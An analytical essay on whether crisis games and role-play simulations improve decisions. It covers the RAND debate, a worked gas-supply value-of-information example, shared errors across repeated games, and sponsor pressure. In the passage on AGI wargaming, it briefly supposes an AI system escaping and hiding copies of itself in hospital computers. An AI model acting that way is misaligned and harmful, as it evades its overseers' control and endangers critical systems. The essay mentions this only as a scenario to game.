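In 1964, Robert Levine, the economist and later Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling, and William Jones, who worked on games at RAND for decades, argued there about the worth of crisis games. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), they circulated their drafts through internal mail, and Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant. RAND published it as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*. Levine was the critic, but a RAND memorandum on a series of its crisis games lists him among the participants. The memorandum also describes the cost of such games as moderate compared with other research techniques.

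Levine worried that a game makes a plausible scenario seem probable, because players spend hours in one story and it comes to feel more real than the ones they didn't play. Tetlock later found some evidence for this when experts gave higher probability estimates after a scenario exercise.

Levine also objected that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenario departs from present events, and the players don't share the characteristics of the people they play. He thought these two biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses for other methods to test, which is the more modest use that defenders of games often fall back on.

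His remaining objection was that if someone could mistake a sentence in a report on a game for a confirmed policy conclusion, someone probably would, even if the game had no value as evidence.

Jones defended the history, writing that an organiser can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. The Arab-Israeli conflict would probably still exist in 1970, and Greece and Turkey would probably keep quarrelling over Cyprus. He did not call such scenarios perfect, but said he could think of worse procedures, such as fighting the last war again. He was right about both quarrels, since Israel and its neighbours went to war in 1967 and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. His method suits disputes with a long past, like the one over gas. It is less useful for a scenario about an escaped AI system, because today's newspapers contain little to start from.

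Schelling defended games by defining them narrowly. A game must have at least two separate groups that make decisions without hearing each other's planning or seeing all of each other's information. Only then can the players misread a threat, miss a concession or bluff successfully, because a single team cannot misunderstand itself. He compared this with a drawing with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else.

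This suggests a use of role-play that takes very little effort. If the official has drafted a warning to the president, she can hand it to a few people playing his staff and ask what they think it threatens. If two of them take it for a bluff, she should probably rewrite it, however little they resemble the real staff. But Schelling's defence doesn't cover a lone player with a one-page scenario or a committee that faces no opponent, and it doesn't address Levine's point about careless readers.

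### What a forecast is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision. Even accurate information has no value in this sense if it could never change the decision.

Suppose the official puts the chance that the president will cut off the gas at 30%. Filling the tanks costs $2 million and protects the country completely. If they are empty when he cuts off the gas, the shortage costs $10 million. The expected cost of leaving them empty is therefore $3 million, so she should fill them. She should fill them whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 20%, because 20% of $10 million is $2 million, the cost of filling them.

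Before deciding, she could ask a group to play the president and his advisers. Suppose these groups make the same choice as the real president 60% of the time, whichever choice he makes. In 100 disputes like this one, he would cut off the gas in 30, and the groups would match him in 18 of those and miss the other 12. He would leave the gas flowing in the other 70, and the groups would match him in 42 of those and wrongly cut it off in 28.

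Her group therefore cuts off the gas in 46 cases, and the real president does the same in 18 of them, or 39%. The group leaves the gas flowing in the other 54 cases, and he cuts it off in 12 of those, or 22%. Both figures are above 20%, so she should fill the tanks whatever the group does. The simulation has no value here because it can't change her choice, even though it can change her estimate a lot.

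If the groups are right 70% of the time and predict no cut-off, the chance of one is only 16%, so she can leave the tanks empty. Over 100 disputes, she would fill them 42 times and suffer nine shortages, at a total cost of $174 million, or $1.74 million per dispute. The simulation saves her $260,000 per dispute, which is the most she should pay for it.

An official who treats the 60% accurate simulation as certain does worse than one who never runs it. She fills the tanks 46 times in 100 and suffers 12 shortages, at an average cost of $2.12 million. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of accuracy. Its last column shows how likely the official must think a cut-off is, before she runs the simulation, for the result to be able to change her choice.

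| Simulation is right | Expected cost, used sensibly | Expected cost, treated as certain | Prior estimates at which it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00m | $2.50m | None |
| 60% | $2.00m | $2.12m | 14% to 27% |
| 70% | $1.74m | $1.74m | 10% to 37% |
| 80% | $1.36m | $1.36m | 6% to 50% |
| 100% | $0.60m | $0.60m | Any |

With a prior estimate of 30%, the simulation must be about 63% accurate before it saves money. Perfect foresight would save only $1.4 million, so no research into the president's intentions is worth more than that, whether it uses a game, a profile or a spy.

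The break-even point depends on the stakes as well as the simulation, and weak information is most useful to someone who has little reason to prefer either choice. If filling the tanks cost $3 million, the official would have no reason to prefer either choice before running the simulation, and the same 60% accurate simulation would cut her expected cost from $3 million to $2.58 million.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a group of players catches 90% of real cut-offs but raises a false alarm in 60% of the other cases. It is right only 55% of the time, but its predictions of no cut-off are so reliable that using it reduces the expected cost to $1.68 million, lower than with the group that was right 70% of the time. Someone testing simulations for this official should therefore report how often they miss a cut-off and how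 often they raise a false alarm. The 62% accuracy that Green measured for role-play can't go straight into the table, because his participants chose among three to six options.

In practice she would rarely know the group's accuracy. If she thinks it is equally likely to be right 50% or 70% of the time, she should treat a single result from it as 60% accurate and ignore it. She would learn which kind of group she has from a record of how its earlier forecasts turned out, so keeping that record is useful even before any single forecast is useful to her.

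### Options that nobody had listed

All of this assumed that the official had only two choices. Suppose the person playing the energy minister asks the official why she doesn't pay another supplier for the right to buy emergency gas. The contract would cost $500,000 now and another $3 million only if the president cuts off the supply. With her estimate of the chance of a cutoff unchanged, the expected cost is $1.4 million, or $600,000 less than filling the tanks. This saving is more than twice what the 70% simulation saved.

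The player who thought of the contract needn't resemble any real minister, and the game could be wrong about everything else. The idea only has to be plausible enough for the official to call the supplier and ask whether such a contract exists. An idea about what the president might do is harder to check. If the player acting as president reduces the gas pressure by a third and blames a faulty pump, the official has learned of a move that her plan may not cover. She can ask engineers whether the move is feasible, but the player's choice is hardly any evidence of how likely the real president is to do the same.

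Schelling gave the best-known argument for using games in this way. In a 1987 essay that the *Conversable Economist* blog (2020) quotes at length, he presented it as an "impossibility theorem" that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the things that would never occur to them. He accepted that games also motivate players and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he thought straightforward analysis could in principle produce the same insights, except those that come from facing another person's moves.

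The theorem is true, but it shows only that the official needs other people. A colleague who reads her plan might also think of the contract. A game is more useful than a colleague when an option becomes apparent only after somebody has moved, as when the president's first step rules out the response she had planned. But the players have blind spots too, and they share them if they all come from the same office. A language model can produce a hundred options in a minute, and for this purpose it doesn't matter much whether it decides like a president. But its options also come from one source, so they may have the same problem.

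RAND's favourite example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, the idea arose from a RAND game in 1961. The two governments set up the line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The game may well have helped, but the editor of *Parade* magazine had publicly called for such a line in 1960, so it was possible to think of the idea without the game.

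A game can also uncover reasons for a choice that looked foolish. The forum post *Wargaming AGI Development* quotes a teacher whose students at an American war college played the war between Athens and Sparta. Four of the five teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, though they all knew that the real expedition had ended in disaster. They explained that Persia was threatening their grain supply from the Black Sea, and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. This gives historians a motive to look for, though it doesn't establish that the Athenians reasoned the same way. In another game the post describes, the American side found that it needed someone to play the Joint Staff and coordinate three wars at once, a role the organisers had not included.

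The post proposes similar games about the development of advanced AI. A sceptic replies there that the subject is too speculative for anyone to design useful scenarios. The post concedes that the games would have no predictive power for now, but argues that they would give people concrete situations to compare with their theories and give players a shared set of events to argue about. That is reasonable, but it answers only part of the objection. The gas official can check the contract with a phone call. Someone who learns in a game that an AI system might hide copies of itself in hospital computers can ask engineers about today's systems, but nobody can yet inspect the future one.

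A discovery also has to reach someone who will act on it. Perla and McGrady, in *Why Wargaming Works*, call wargaming's record uneven. They contrast the American navy's games between the world wars with a 2004 game, run for FEMA, about a hurricane striking New Orleans. Katrina flooded the city a year later.

### Running it again

Repeating a simulation that is worthless on its own can make it useful if the errors are independent. Suppose that eleven groups play the gas president and that each is right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 75% of the time, and the official's expected cost would fall to $1.54 million.

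But the groups all read the same briefing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it points them towards the president's real choice, in which case 90% of groups make that choice, and a 40% chance that it misleads them, in which case only 15% of groups make the president's choice. A single group is still right 60% of the time, but now so is the majority of eleven, because the majority nearly always follows the briefing. A thousand groups would do no better. The official would typically see nine or ten of the eleven groups agree, and could mistake this for strong evidence about the president when it mostly reflects the briefing.

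Repeating a simulation averages out errors that vary between runs, such as a player's bad mood or an unlucky dice roll, but not errors that every run shares. Shared errors may come from the facilitator's theory of the president, the players' profession, the language model behind every persona, or the premise that the crisis begins with a threat to the gas supply.

A simulation's players and design can strongly affect its results, as an early example from RAND shows. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the "Cold War Games" that RAND's mathematics and social science divisions created in the early 1950s to study the effect of nuclear weapons on war and politics. The mathematicians' games quickly escalated to nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. An air force general who commissioned ten games from either division would probably have received consistent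 results, but those results would have been wrong if the other division was right.

To find a shared error, the organiser has to change whatever might be causing it. A second person could write a separate briefing, as Armstrong advised, or half the groups could be made up of diplomats and half of energy traders. If the diplomats keep the gas flowing and the traders cut it off, the official learns that her answer depends on who plays the roles. She would not have learned this from ten more groups of diplomats. If both kinds of group agree, she has somewhat better grounds for trusting the result, though they may still share a view of the president that they got from the newspapers.

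An article in War on the Rocks makes this argument for the Pentagon's Vietnam games, whose findings stayed remarkably consistent even though the players, scenario and design changed. That consistency is better evidence than the same number of identical games would have provided, although the American teams' strategy hardly varied.

Varied games are difficult to compare, however. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, warned that games in which players can attempt anything are hard to compare rigorously. They also rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end. The Hoover Institution still wants researchers to look for patterns of behaviour across games, and another article in War on the Rocks proposes to make this easier with games built like experiments, which hold most conditions constant and are run many times. Such games can measure the effect of whatever the organiser varies. But every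 run shares any error in the conditions held constant, and the large number of runs makes such an error easier to overlook.

### Soldiers with the wrong map

Some people defend rough models by arguing that even a wrong one can help. They often tell a story made famous by Karl Weick, an American scholar of organisations. During the First World War, a Hungarian scouting party got lost in the Alps in a snowstorm. The men had given up hope when one of them found a map in his pocket. They calmed down, made camp, waited for the snow to stop and walked back to their unit, where their lieutenant saw that the map was of the Pyrenees. Weick's moral was that when you are lost, "any old map will do", a line he borrowed from a banker to whom he had told the story.

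The story's origins are doubtful. In *Substitutes for strategy research* (2006), Basbøll and Graham traced Weick's version to a 1977 poem by the Czech immunologist Miroslav Holub. Weick and a co-author had printed the poem almost word for word in 1982, without credit and as fact. They also moved the story to Switzerland, a neutral country where Hungarian troops would have had no reason to be. In *Karl Weick and I* (2006), Basbøll notes that the story's moral had become a central tenet of a whole approach to organisations. The story goes back to the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who served in the war as a medical student. A colleague published it in 1972 as one that Szent-Györgyi had told him. So the best evidence for the event is a second-hand account printed more than fifty years later.

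A parable doesn't have to be true, but people use this one as evidence that wrong maps work. In *When do stories work?*, Gelman and Basbøll (2014) argue that a story without a source is poor evidence because tellers can reshape it to suit any conclusion. The statistician Andrew Gelman shows this happening in a blog post, *“Any old map will do”* (2012). In the 1972 version, the map only gives the men confidence. By 1995, Weick was using the story to advise leaders to instil confidence in their followers, get them moving and watch closely for signs of where they were. According to a later account of one of his talks, he concluded that any old story will do as well. Responding to criticism in 2006, Weick wrote that he would have changed nothing except to add a footnote saying "source unknown".

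Even if every word of the story is true, it doesn't fully support its moral. The men sensibly stayed put until they could see, and the map helped by keeping them from despair. When they did walk, they could correct their course at every step by looking at the ground. We would not have heard about a party that trusted the wrong map and walked over a cliff. In a comment under Gelman's post, Basbøll similarly complains that Weick offers no way to tell in advance when a wrong map will help and when it will harm.

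The gas official is badly placed to use a wrong map, because she wouldn't discover the error until the president cut off the supply, when it would be too late to fill the tanks. The 60% simulation costs her money only if she believes it. A rough simulation could still serve the same purpose as the map if her committee were so divided about the president that it had stopped meeting. An hour of role-play might get the committee to inspect the tanks and call other suppliers, which make sense whatever he intends. A firm chairman might achieve the same without a simulation.

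### Pressure from sponsors and senior players

The errors discussed so far were honest ones, but people around a game can also bend its results. In a talk to fellow wargamers, *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) names three groups with the power to do this: the game director's superiors, the senior officers who lead the teams, and the sponsor who ordered the game. They outrank the director but seldom know how to design a game, and they may have a stake in the answer.

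Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while it was under way. The game's director lacked the skill and courage to object, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer. Another time, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what their chief most wanted to learn and saw no need for the two to meet. He insisted on a meeting, and the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff, so a game based on their account would have been designed around the wrong question.

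The physicist David Goodstein found that in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to repeat exactly. Downes-Martin warns that games about national security can easily meet all three conditions. He concludes that game directors should plan for the temptation to cheat, not that most wargamers give in to it.

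In the gas example, suppose the minister makes it known that he doesn't want to pay for the reserves, and the organisers soften the president's character. The players now predict only 40% of real cut-offs, but they correctly leave the gas flowing in 90% of the other cases. This simulation is right 75% of the time. But when the players leave the gas flowing, there is still a 22% chance of a real cut-off, so the official should fill the tanks anyway. If she follows the simulation instead, her expected cost is $2.18 million, more than with the unsoftened simulation, which was right only 60% of the time.

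Downes-Martin and colleagues argue that the opposite of a useful game is one that seems valid but leads the decision maker to a poor choice. Such a game has negative utility, while a game that everybody recognises as bad wastes only time and money. Rubel warns in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that worthless or misleading games can look successful, and that people have little incentive to criticise an expensive one.

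The group advises letting the sponsor play the opponent but never the home side or the adjudicator, having independent reviewers examine the design, and making sure the home side can lose. It also recommends that directors keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that he accepts the results, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. This is harder to follow, because a director who makes a simulated president less aggressive to match the minister's expectations could claim to be helping him accept the results while actually letting his preconceptions drive the design.

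Downes-Martin's remedy is for the director to spend an hour with the sponsor before any design begins. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't have it already and when he is leaving his post. The last question matters because officers often move on after a year or two, and a result that arrives after the sponsor has left may go unread. If a superior still orders a change during play, the director explains the likely damage, complies and records the change in the report, which protects later readers more than it protects the game. This advice comes from practitioners' experience, and nobody has counted how often sponsors distort results or tested whether the four questions stop them.

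### Choosing a method, or none

The easiest useful step is to write down, before commissioning a simulation, what the decision would be today and what result would change it. The gas official would write down the 20% threshold, her estimate of 30% and a guess at how far a simulation could move that estimate. This takes a few minutes, and if no believable result would move her estimate across the threshold, she can skip the simulation.

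Her estimate should usually come from a method that takes less work than simulation. If this president and others like him have made forty such threats and carried out two, the base rate is 5%. Even a simulation that is right 70% of the time could raise her estimate of the chance of a cut-off only to 11%, so she should leave the tanks empty without running one. When there are too few cases to count, experts who know two or three closely similar cases can work through them methodically, as Green and Armstrong's experts did. If the dispute is moving quickly and the question is precise, such as whether the gas will stop before 1 March, several forecasters with some training in probability can each give a figure and revise it as the news changes. Averaging their estimates takes a few hours of their time, and she can later score the average against what happened.

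A rough simulation is worth running as a forecast when those methods leave her close to the threshold and the outcome depends on how the two sides respond to each other. Role-play has a measured advantage in forecasting that kind of outcome. She also needs some record of how often similar simulations were right about similar decisions. She should run several sessions with different briefings and different kinds of players, and use the result to adjust her estimate, not replace it. The exercise has to cost less than it could save, which in her case was $260,000 at 70% accuracy.

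The conditions are looser when the goal is to find options. One or two sessions are enough to start, and the players mainly need to know about gas contracts and pipelines. The plan must still be open to change, and someone must check the ideas afterwards. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce subjects for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. An organiser who wants options should therefore ask a broad question. The report should leave out how many sessions ended in a cut-off, because Levine was probably right about what readers would do with that number.

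Sometimes the official should not run even a rough simulation. If the tanks take six weeks to fill and the president's deadline is in seven, spending a month on a game would leave her too little time to fill them. If the minister has already decided and wants to use a game to announce the decision, the honest course is to tell him that he needs something other than a game, an option Downes-Martin leaves open to a game's director. If filling the tanks cost $200,000 instead of $2 million, she should fill them without running a game first.
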